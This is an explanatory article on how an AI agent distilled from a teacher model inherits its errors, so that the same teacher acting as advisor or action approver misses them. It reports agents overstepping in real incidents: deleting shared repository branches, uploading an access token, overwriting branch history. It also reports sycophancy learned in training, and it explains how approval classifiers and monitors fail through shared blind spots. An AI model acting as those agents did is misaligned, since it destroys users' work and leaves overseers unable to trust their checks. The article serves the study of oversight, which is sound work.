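# Inherited errors when an AI agent is trained from its own AI advisor

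## What does it mean for an agent to consult the model it was trained from?

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a user's behalf by reading files, running commands, sending messages and deleting things. Developers often train such a model, called the student, partly on the outputs of another model, called the teacher. This practice is known as distillation. The student becomes an agent once somebody deploys it and lets it choose actions. Because agents make mistakes, some developers also give them an advisor, a second model that the agent consults, or that checks its actions, while it works. The teacher can also be the advisor, in which case it checks the work of an agent it helped to shape and may approve a mistake because it taught the agent to make it.

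Frontier laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) also describes distilled versions adapted to specialised fields such as the life sciences. Developers also distill from other organisations' models. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, and the research institute Ai2's Olmo models draw on a mix of open and closed models.

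### An office agent and its teacher

Suppose an accounting firm lets an agent manage its client records. The agent can archive a file, delete it, or send it outside the firm. Deleting and sending are hard to undo, so the firm makes the agent consult its advisor, which is also its teacher, before doing either. The firm must keep each file for six years after it stops working for the client, but the teacher counts the six years from the client's last invoice. For most clients the two dates fall within weeks of each other, so the error does little harm. But if the firm kept advising a client for two years after the last invoice, the error would lead to the file being deleted two years early.

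Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar real incidents, taken from an internal log of misbehaviour by the company's coding agent. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of a code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A third, asked by a user to cancel "my job", picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

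### How a teacher trains a student

The simplest method is to fine-tune the student on text that the teacher wrote. The teacher produces rollouts (complete responses or sequences of actions), the developer stores them, and the student learns to predict them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The office agent might learn from thousands of recorded sessions in which the teacher tidied files. Developers often filter these recordings first. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), a study of how to merge several expert models into one, stores only rollouts in which the expert succeeded. This kind of filter removes only the errors that someone has a test for. For example, a test that only checks for expired files still on the disk would pass every session in which the teacher used the wrong date.

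Model-written text can also enter the training data long before the final stage of training. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers used a previous-generation model, OLMo 2 Instruct 32B, to write the synthetic exercises that train the new model to handle long documents.

Text records only the word the teacher chose. The teacher computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary before each choice, and a developer with access to those probabilities can train the student to match them, in which case they are called soft labels. If the teacher gives "delete" a probability of 0.80, "archive" 0.15 and "ask" 0.05, the student learns to favor "delete" and also how likely to make the alternatives. In the same way, it learns the teacher's level of confidence in the wrong date.

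When either method uses stored teacher rollouts, the student sees only situations that the teacher got into. On-policy distillation removes this limitation by having the student write its own rollouts, which the teacher grades token by token. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the version common in recent training recipes, in which the grade is the teacher's log-probability for the token minus the student's. Suppose the student, at the point of decision, gives "keep" a probability of 0.4 and happens to choose it. If the teacher gives "keep" 0.8, the grade is ln(0.8/0.4), about +0.69, and training makes the choice more likely. If the teacher gives it only 0.1, because by its count the six years are up, the grade is about −1.39 and training makes the right answer less likely. The grade measures agreement with the teacher, so it reflects correctness only as far as the teacher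 is correct. A training run may stop well short of full agreement.

Two technical reports show how much a student's training can depend on this signal. *Motif 3* (2026) describes training seven specialist models and routing each of the student's rollouts to the specialist for its field. The developers switched off rewards from automatic checks of the results, so at this stage the student learned only from the specialists' probabilities. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the student had two teachers, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversational behaviour. The second teacher is a natural candidate for safety advisor, but it has already supplied the student's training on safety.

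A teacher can also shape a student by comparing pairs of answers and marking the better one in each, without writing anything the student copies. Training then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines such a stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), in the training of Olmo 3. A GPT model judged 125,000 of the pairs. Another 125,000 had no judge. For those, the developers took the preferred answer from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a very small Qwen3 model, on the heuristic that the large model's answer would be better. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often as before. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone left the rate lower than training on the large-versus-small pairs alone, so the source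 of the preferences affected a trait that neither set was meant to teach.

The most direct route is to copy the teacher's weights and train the copy further. The student then starts with all of the teacher's errors, and later training has to remove them. Developers combine the routes freely. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation*, for example, the experts and the student all start from the same pretrained base model, and the student also learns from the experts. A mistake they share may therefore come from the base model or from what the experts taught the student.

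### What the advisor does at run time

An advisor may give advice when the agent calls for it. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* announced a tool of this kind in April 2026. Sonnet or Haiku, the company's cheaper models, carries out the task and consults the stronger Opus, which returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Advisor tool*, the agent decides when to call, but the call contains no question. The server sends the advisor the full transcript so far, including tool results, and the advisor has no tools of its own. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* lists some typical times to call: before committing to an approach, when an error keeps recurring, and before declaring a task complete.

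This design depends on the agent having a reason to ask. An office agent that has thoroughly learned the invoice rule has no doubts about the date, so it might never consult anyone about it unless prompted. In practice, agents do ask too rarely. In Anthropic's internal tests, a short reminder to Haiku agents that had not yet called the advisor raised their pass rate by roughly 7 percentage points. The advisor also relies on the evidence the agent has collected. If the agent never opened the client's correspondence, the transcript doesn't show when the work really ended, and an advisor without tools cannot look it up.

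When the advisor's role is to approve actions, a rule triggers the check, regardless of how confident the agent is. For example, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. To act outside it, Codex must request approval, and the request can go to a separate reviewer agent instead of a person. The reviewer allows or denies the action and gives a reason. After a denial, Codex must find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user.

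Approving models differ a good deal in what they are shown. Claude Code's auto mode shows its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, and removes tool results because they could contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier cannot always tell where a detail came from. In the accounting firm, such a classifier would see "clear out the expired files" and a command to delete a named folder, but no dates.

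The third role is review after the work is finished, as when one model reads another's code before a person merges it. For code, this is often early enough to fix mistakes. But if an agent has deleted a file with no backup or emailed a record to a stranger, the reviewer can only report the mistake, so the firm in the example requires approval beforehand.

### The near-circle

The teacher's belief about the six years goes into the training data. The agent learns it, applies it to a client's file, and proposes a deletion. The teacher approves the proposal because it contains the same calculation the teacher would have made. The two models agree, but both opinions come from the same belief, so the second adds less evidence than it appears to. Auditors call the human version of this problem the self-review threat, which is the risk that someone will not properly evaluate a result that rests on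 their own earlier judgement.

Any value in consulting the advisor comes from the ways its judgment can differ from the agent's. Students do not copy their teachers exactly, and most also learn from other sources. The advisor also answers a different question, often with different instructions and evidence. For example, the agent may have been told to tidy the records, while the advisor is asked whether a particular file can be deleted. And a model may recognise that an answer is wrong even if it would have given the same answer itself. Researchers call the amount by which a model judges answers better than it produces them the generation-verification gap.

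How much the gaps help depends on the kind of mistake the agent has made. The invoice rule is an inherited error, meaning that the teacher makes it too and that training on the teacher caused the agent to make it. If the agent instead mixes up two clients called Harmon and Harman and proposes to delete the wrong one's file, and the teacher would have kept them apart given the same task, the error is an own slip. A teacher can be a good check on own slips, provided it sees enough to notice the mix-up, while being close to useless on the invoice rule. A single miss rate, the share of the agent's errors that the advisor fails to flag, combines both kinds of error.

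Some errors fit neither description. Teacher and student may both be wrong because they share a base model, or because both were trained on the same mistaken web pages. An advisor is as likely to miss such an error as it is an inherited one, but cleaner teacher rollouts would not fix it. To show that an error is inherited, one needs to know how the student would have behaved without that teacher. Li and colleagues therefore planted an error, fine-tuning teachers to end a list one item early in about a fifth of their outputs. The students had made this error in at most one of 808 samples before distillation, and a teacher trained on unaltered lists served as a control. A firm that buys a finished agent has no such control.

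### What developers have documented

Public accounts usually describe either how an agent was trained or which model it consults, but not both. *Motif 3* and the *Beam Model Technical Report* identify the teachers and describe how they trained the student. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of advisors and approvers identify the checking model and give prices, benchmark scores or catch rates, but don't specify whose outputs trained the agent. Opus may have helped train the Sonnet or Haiku it advises, which would fit what Anthropic writes about laboratories distilling their own models, but this is a guess.

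The closest documented case is OpenAI's code reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025) describes the Codex model that writes code and the one that reviews it as "the same underlying model with different tasks". Neither taught the other, but any weakness in the underlying model could affect both. The reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes that Codex had written entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on code written by Codex, but acknowledge that no clean direct measurement exists.

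The percentages cannot settle the question, because an error that neither the writer nor the reviewer recognises draws no comment and is counted in neither figure. A second test has a related problem. The team gave the reviewer varying amounts of computation and counted how many known issues it found. With less computation, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. But the known issues were comments that an earlier code-review model had made and people had then confirmed, so the test left out whatever this line of models tends to overlook.

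Meanwhile, approval by a model has become routine. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a reviewer, running on GPT-5.4 Thinking, that rules on Codex's requests to leave the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer received 720 and approved 713. A 99% approval rate would be expected if nearly all requests were harmless, but a reviewer that shared the agent's blind spots would produce it too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. An October update extended the plan to most Claude apps, which brings the practice closer to offices like the one above.

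The case for these systems is strong when the alternative is a tired human. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through permission prompts, after researchers had replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. But the researchers chose those commands, so the result covers dangers introduced from outside and doesn't show how well the classifier catches errors a Claude model tends to make itself. OpenAI's figure of 90.3% for overeager actions also comes from synthetic cases.

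The classifier, which ran on Sonnet 4.6, let through 17% (about nine) of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had actually attempted in sessions at Anthropic. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the branch's history. An overeager agent misreads the user in much the same way when it proposes such an action. The two models may share a weakness, or the instructions may have been ambiguous enough to mislead any reader, and nine misses are too few to tell.

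### When the lineage is unknown

A firm worried about inherited errors might choose an advisor from a different company. That helps only if the other company's model had no part in training the agent, and the firm may have no way to find out. Some cross-company distillation is authorised. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI and others offer distillation tools to enterprise customers. Other distillation is done without any announcement. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, said that OpenAI and Google had also released information about distillation attempts by Chinese firms. American developers do it as well. Interconnects recounts that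 the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI revealed that xAI had been distilling from OpenAI.

An agent can also descend from its advisor indirectly, through other models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines generated early training data for its Inkling model using other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and two other developers of distilling Claude. This does not show that Claude's outputs reached Inkling, but a firm that deployed Inkling with Claude as its outside advisor could not rule it out from the public record. The same article describes developers buying logs of other people's conversations with Western models, made through legitimate accounts. A developer that trains on purchased logs may not know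 which model wrote each answer.

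## How much does a check add when it shares the agent's errors?

Even a firm that cannot trace its agent's lineage can ask how many mistakes get past the advisor. A mistake goes uncaught when the agent errs and the advisor fails to flag the error:

P(uncaught error) = P(agent errs) × P(advisor misses | agent errs)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the last term is the miss rate. If the agent errs on 5% of its actions and the advisor misses 10% of those errors, one action in 200 is an uncaught error. The formula holds whether or not the two models are related, but a relationship between them changes the miss rate.

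An advisor that decides correctly 96% of the time may miss far more than 4% of the agent's errors. Accuracy is an average over all actions, and the agent gets most of those right. The miss rate covers only the actions the agent gets wrong, and the advisor may be much less accurate on those. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, therefore argues that a checker's miss rate has to be measured on errors made by the model it will check, because a checker can be excellent at catching other errors and poor at catching those.

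In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had one OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, judge solutions to school maths problems without seeing the correct answers. The solutions came from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The judge missed 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. The judge and the problems stayed the same, so an advisor's miss rate depends on which agent it is checking.

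### An invented example with 10,000 actions

Suppose the accounting firm's advisor reviews 10,000 proposed actions, each a choice between two options, such as deleting a file or keeping it. All the numbers here are invented. The agent errs on 500 of the actions. The advisor, deciding alone with the same evidence, would err on 400. Assume for now that the advisor objects whenever it would have decided differently, so it misses exactly those of the agent's errors that it would have made itself.

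If the two models' errors are independent, the advisor is wrong on 4% of the agent's errors, the same rate as on everything else, so it misses 20 of them.

Now suppose that the agent inherited 300 of its errors from the advisor, for instance through the invoice rule. The advisor misses all 300. The advisor's other 100 errors fall among the remaining 9,700 actions, which include the agent's 200 other errors. If the advisor's 100 errors fall at random, it misses about 2 of those 200 (200 × 100/9,700), so about 302 errors go uncaught in total.

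| | Independent errors | 300 inherited errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,120 | 9,402 |
| Agent wrong, advisor right (caught) | 480 | 198 |
| Agent right, advisor wrong (false alarm) | 380 | 98 |
| Both wrong (uncaught) | 20 | 302 |
| Miss rate | 4% | 60% |
| Agreement on right and wrong | 91.4% | 97.0% |

Each model has the same accuracy in both columns. Agreement rises by less than six percentage points, while uncaught errors rise fifteenfold. Agreement is a poor warning sign because it consists mostly of cases that both models get right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent models that are each 90% accurate will agree at least 81% of the time by chance.

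A firm that looked only at the advisor's objections would probably prefer the related advisor. It objects 296 times and is right 67% of the time, while the independent advisor objects 860 times and is right 56% of the time. If the firm used the number of objections to estimate how often the agent errs, the agent would also seem to have improved. Rajput and colleagues saw something similar when they repeatedly fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter student on corrections of the answers that the judge had rejected. The error rate of the delivered answers, as estimated from the judge's verdicts, stayed at about 3%, while the true rate moved between 14% and 32%. They ran this only once, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

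### What the advisor still catches

The related advisor in the example is still worth having. It catches 198 of the 200 slips that were the agent's own, such as the Harmon and Harman mix-up, which cuts uncaught errors from 500 to 302. That reduction is its residual assurance, the protection it still provides despite having trained the agent.

Asking the advisor again would add almost nothing. Han models a chain of checks in which an answer goes through only if every check accepts it. If the checks share a blind spot, the errors that survive the early checks are mainly those the later checks will also miss. In one simulated case, half the answers started out wrong and each check missed 30% of errors on average. Five independent checks would leave 0.24% of the accepted answers wrong, but five moderately correlated checks left 4.7% wrong. If the checker misses some errors every time, no number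 of checks will remove them, so the 300 files with the wrong date would still go even if the firm consulted its advisor a hundred times about each action.

The miss rate also needs to be read alongside the number of false alarms, because an advisor that objected to everything would miss nothing. The independent advisor in the table catches 282 more errors than the related one and raises 282 more false alarms. The two increases are equal because both models' accuracy is held fixed. The extra false alarms are worthwhile when each takes someone a minute to check a file and a miss destroys the file, but less so for actions that are easy to undo.

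The figure of 20 also depends on a person looking into all 860 objections and getting each one right. If the firm instead let the advisor's decision stand whenever the two models differed, every action would follow the advisor's decision, and 400 would be wrong in either column.

Rajput and colleagues found a similar drawback when they used a stronger judge, GPT-4.1, on harder maths problems. It missed only about 5% of the wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter student. But it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected roughly 9 of every 61 correct ones.

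### Measuring the overlap with phi

Since agreement says so little, statisticians often use the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Here the variables are whether the agent errs and whether the advisor would err. If a is the agent's error rate, b is the advisor's, and j is the share of actions on which both err, then

φ = (j − ab) / √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

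The top line is the amount by which joint errors exceed what independence would produce. The bottom line puts the result on a common scale, so that 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the two models err on exactly the same actions. For the 300 inherited errors,

φ = (0.0302 − 0.05 × 0.04) / √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 0.66

Phi cannot reach 1 when the agent's and advisor's error rates differ. If all 400 of the advisor's errors were among the agent's 500, phi would be 0.89.

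A phi that looks small can still do a lot of damage. Solving the formula for the miss rate, j/a, gives

miss rate = b + φ × √(b(1 − b)(1 − a)/a)

With the firm's error rates, the square root is about 0.85, so a phi of only 0.1 raises the miss rate from 4% to about 12.5%, and uncaught errors from 20 to about 63. This effect grows as the agent's errors become rarer, because a few shared errors then make up a large part of the total.

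Phi counts two models as failing together even when they give different wrong answers. Goel and colleagues note this weakness in error correlations generally. When the only options are deleting and keeping, two models that are both wrong must have given the same answer, but an agent that drafts a letter or writes code can go wrong in many ways.

### Does the advisor miss exactly what it would get wrong?

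The example assumed so, but a real advisor may do better or worse. If it would have made a different mistake from the agent's, it may notice that the two answers don't match and object. But models often make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined tests whose questions have three wrong options each, so two mistaken models guessing at random would agree a third of the time. Two Llama models, one of which appears to build on the other, agreed 97% of the time when both were wrong. The study also found that models agreed more on errors when they came from the same developer or were more accurate.

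This kind of luck hardly ever occurs with inherited errors, because the agent learned the teacher's own mistake. But the miss rate could still fall below 60% if the teacher is better at judging answers than at producing them.

The advisor may also approve an error it would have avoided itself, either because the agent's explanation persuades it or because the transcript lacks the evidence it needs. These errors would be in addition to the 302.

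### Programs that failed together

Software engineers met the same problem decades ago. To make critical software reliable, some proposed having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output, which works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Students at two universities wrote the programs from one specification, without discussing the project with each other. Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of a million random tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson did not blame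 the specification for these shared failures. For example, more than one student had checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and had forgotten that 180 degrees also counts.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail on the same input even when the programmers have no contact. They defined the difficulty of an input as the share of programmers whose programs would fail on it. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail is then the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of difficulty across inputs. Failures are independent only if that variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard.

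Suppose that neither of the accounting firm's models trained the other, but that 1,000 of the 10,000 actions are hard. The agent errs on 400 of the hard actions and 100 of the easy ones, and the advisor errs on 310 and 90. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both will err on about 124 hard actions and one easy one. That makes about 125 uncaught errors, compared with the 20 expected if errors were independent across all 10,000 actions, even though each model's overall accuracy is the same as before. A firm that saw this difference might wrongly blame distillation.

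Rajput and colleagues found that the judge missed a larger share of the errors made by larger students, which they attribute to those errors being subtler. Hard cases may also explain part of this result. A larger student solves more of the easy problems, so its remaining errors will tend to be on problems that the judge also finds hard.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* later extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by deliberately different methods, and showed that this diversity makes the programs less likely to fail together. An advisor with a different training history from the agent's might help for the same reason, but only if that history leads it to make different errors.

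Recent experiments with AI suggest that this is hard. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the interceptor experiment with coding agents from several companies. Among the 48 programs that passed the initial screening, two or more failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. In 158 pairs, the programs came from different agent systems and each failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs (phi = 1). Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

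When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures still fell, from 387 to 131 per million tests. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group of three.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the effect of a shared model from that of hard problems. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems, and the study compared the benefit of voting among three programs with the benefit that independent failures would have given. Voting achieved 44% of that benefit when the three programs came from different models and 27% when one model wrote all three. Most of the loss therefore occurred even with different models, and using a single model increased it. However, voting among three programs differs from approval by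 an advisor, and none of these models was chosen because it had taught another.

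## What does a guarantee based on deference promise when the mentor is the teacher?

An advisor can correct only the actions it sees, and in many designs the agent decides which ones to show it. Several researchers have studied that decision using mathematical models in which an agent learns from a mentor, defers to the mentor when unsure, and asks less often as it learns. They proved that such an agent can become about as safe as its mentor. The proofs concern idealised learners, not language models, but they show what an agent can gain by asking. The mentors in these papers are mostly people, such as a doctor supervising an AI doctor. If the mentor is the model that trained the agent, the proofs still hold, but being as safe as the mentor then includes making the teacher's mistakes.

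### An imitator that asks when its guesses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies an agent whose only aim is to act as a demonstrator would. The agent runs continuously and cannot restart after a mistake. It begins with a list of policies the demonstrator might be following, each of which gives a probability to every action in every situation. Each policy starts with a prior weight, and weight shifts towards the policies that best predict the demonstrator's actions. The agent considers only the policies with the most weight. A parameter, α, sets the cut-off, and a smaller α includes more policies.

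For each action, the agent takes the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it. These values usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks with the remaining probability. Suppose two policies remain for the accounting firm's teacher. One gives deleting a file a probability of 0.8 and keeping it 0.2, and the other gives 0.3 and 0.7. The agent deletes with probability 0.3, keeps with probability 0.2 and asks with probability 0.5. When it asks, the demonstrator chooses the action. But if the six years are up by the teacher's count, and both policies therefore give deleting 0.95 and keeping 0.05, the values add up to 1 and the agent never asks.

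Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step, A the number of possible actions, and w the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that

E[sum of θ³ over all steps] ≤ A × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

Because the total is finite, the agent must ask less and less. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true policy also stays among those the agent takes seriously throughout its life, and the agent's choices then converge on the demonstrator's. The safety theorem covers any bad event B over a fixed number of steps. If the true policy stays among those the agent takes seriously, the probability of B with the agent in charge goes to zero as the probability of B with the demonstrator in charge goes to zero.

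The bound is very loose. With two actions, 10,000 steps, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, it drops below 1 only if the demonstrator's own chance of causing the event is under about 10^−1,600,000. The theorem is therefore useful for the kind of guarantee it provides rather than for its numerical values.

The proofs assume that the true policy is on the agent's list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. The safety theorem also assumes that the environment responds the same way whoever acts. Neither the proofs nor the theorem requires the demonstrator to be competent. In their toy simulation, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to a travel agency's fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator asked her about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit. But this demonstrator always knew what the clients wanted. If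 she had lost a client by misjudging their tastes, a faithful imitator would have lost that client too.

### An agent that also seeks reward

The agent in Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, has its own goal, to collect reward. It holds a weighted list of world models and keeps the most likely ones until they cover a fraction β of its belief, say 95%. It picks the course of action with the best worst-case reward across those models. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and estimates the reward from letting that mentor act in that world. It hands over control if this estimate beats its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case estimate is zero.

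Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking goes to zero and that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor. If V is expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, then with probability 1

lim inf (V of agent − V of mentor) ≥ 0

They also prove a safety result about events that have never happened. For any such event E, within a broad class that the designer fixes in advance,

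P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true model of the world and c is a positive constant that depends on E. A designer can therefore bring the probability closer to 1 by raising β, without having to describe the event. The result assumes that the agent's lists include the true model of the world and the mentor's true policy.

The theorem makes an exception for actions that the mentor chooses. If the accounting firm's teacher takes over once and deletes a file too early, that sets a precedent, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent won't do the same. Cohen and Hutter therefore apply the result to catastrophes that "we trust the mentor not to cause".

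Because this agent seeks reward, it can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. Similarly, an office agent could unlearn the invoice rule if its reward fell whenever a file was deleted too soon. It could not if the reward measured only how tidy the disk was or came from the teacher.

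Cohen and Hutter also point out that a mentor relied on to step in may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if it would never have taken that path itself. The mentors in these theorems choose actions, whereas an advisor that approves actions has to recognise bad ones, so a teacher that acts safely could still be a poor reviewer.

### An agent that asks about unfamiliar cases

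Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider mistakes that nobody can repair. At each step the agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks. Each action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent never observes μ, and learns only what the mentor would do, and only when it asks. Multiplying the values of μ over all steps gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and the agent's regret is the difference between the mentor's chance and its own:

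R = (product of μ for the mentor's actions) − (product of μ for the agent's actions)

The agent asks the mentor at random now and then. It also asks when it has not seen the mentor choose its intended action in a close enough situation. If n numbers describe each situation and the agent acts for T steps, its expected regret shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T, up to a constant factor. The share of steps on which it asks also goes to zero as T grows.

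For this to work, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Without that condition, any agent that asks at a vanishing rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. Plaut and colleagues also assume that what the mentor does in one situation is a reasonable guide to similar ones. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and x′ is another situation, then for some constant L

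|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

A consistent mistake satisfies this perfectly. If the teacher would wrongly delete both of two similar files, the left side is zero.

An agent can also have low regret and still be unsafe, if its teacher is unsafe over many actions. If each of the teacher's actions has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe, its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 actions is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. An agent that was certain to cause a catastrophe would then have a regret of only about 0.00005. Plaut and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no almost-always-safe mentor exists for it.

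A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward in a world where actions have lasting effects. It again measures regret against a mentor who may be imperfect. It contrasts this with an earlier result by Kosoy, in which the agent's reward can approach the best possible even though the mentor's does not. Kosoy's mentor may be mediocre, but it must take only safe actions and sometimes take the best one. A teacher that always counts from the last invoice fails both conditions on the affected files.

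### Which errors asking can correct

An agent that imitates its teacher can correct mistakes in copying by asking what the teacher would do. For example, it can ask if it isn't sure whether the teacher would treat Harmon and Harman as the same client. But if the teacher's invoice rule is wrong, the agent will get the same wrong rule when it asks about invoices.

In the example with 10,000 actions, a perfect imitator of the teacher would lose the agent's own 200 slips, keep the 300 inherited errors and pick up the teacher's other 100. It would make 400 errors instead of 500, but further imitation could not lower that number.

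Cascades, in which a small model handles easy questions and passes hard ones to a large model, use a similar division. *Gatekeeper* (2025) trains the small model to be confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. It assumes the small model makes all of the large model's mistakes plus some extra ones, so passing a question on can fix only the extra ones. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) shows that the best rule for passing questions on depends on the confidence of both models, because there is little point in asking a model that will also be wrong. A system designed to save money might therefore learn not to consult the teacher about shared errors, which would still need a different check.

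### Does the student inherit the teacher's confidence?

The agents in the theorems calculate their uncertainty from explicit lists of possibilities. A language model has no such list, so a simple rule is to have it ask the mentor whenever its confidence falls below some threshold. That rule fails if the student has learned both the teacher's mistake and the teacher's confidence in it.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) compares a teacher with two students on multiple-choice questions. The teacher was 74.5% confident on average but right only 44.7% of the time. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities was 48% confident and right 26.6% of the time, so it was still overconfident by about 21 percentage points.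 The other student learned from a probe, a small classifier that reads the teacher's internal activations. It was 35.5% confident and right 29.4% of the time. The teacher's activations evidently held information about its uncertainty that was missing from its stated probabilities.

A student can also learn unwarranted confidence. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, examine on-policy self-distillation, where one model is both teacher and student but sees extra material, such as a correct solution, when it acts as the teacher. The student learns to express the confidence of a model that has seen the solution. On science questions, one such method raised the average stated confidence of Qwen3-8B from 90% to 97%, and its accuracy from 31% to 49%. Accuracy rose by more than confidence in all eight comparisons they report, so the gap between the two narrowed. This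 weakens their claim that on-policy distillation traps models in severe overconfidence. Still, an agent with an average confidence of 97% will seldom fall below a threshold for asking its mentor, even though it is wrong about half the time.

The remedy replaces the confidence the student would copy with the share of the student's own attempts that pass a test. This lowered average confidence on the science questions to 38%, which was too low. The remedy also depends on the test being right. If the office agent's test wrongly used the invoice date, the agent would pass every time and learn to be certain.

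In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on their own answers to factual questions. When they left the stated confidence alone, the student remained nearly as badly calibrated as the original. Replacing it with a probe's estimate reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy on new sets of questions from 0.54 to 0.11 for one model. But one training example wrongly names York, not Glasgow, as the first British European City of Culture. Relabelling only reduced its confidence from 85% to 66%, so an agent told to ask whenever it was less than 60% confident still wouldn't have asked.

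Other studies show that calibration does not always pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), which trained image classifiers partly on blended pictures, a student was better calibrated than its overconfident teacher. But *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that a student can learn to match its teacher's answers without becoming well calibrated. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the difference can grow during long tasks, because small errors in imitation lead the student into situations the teacher would have avoided. Developers can also train for calibration, as *Only Say What You Know* (2026) does by using on-policy distillation to teach a smaller model when to commit to an answer.

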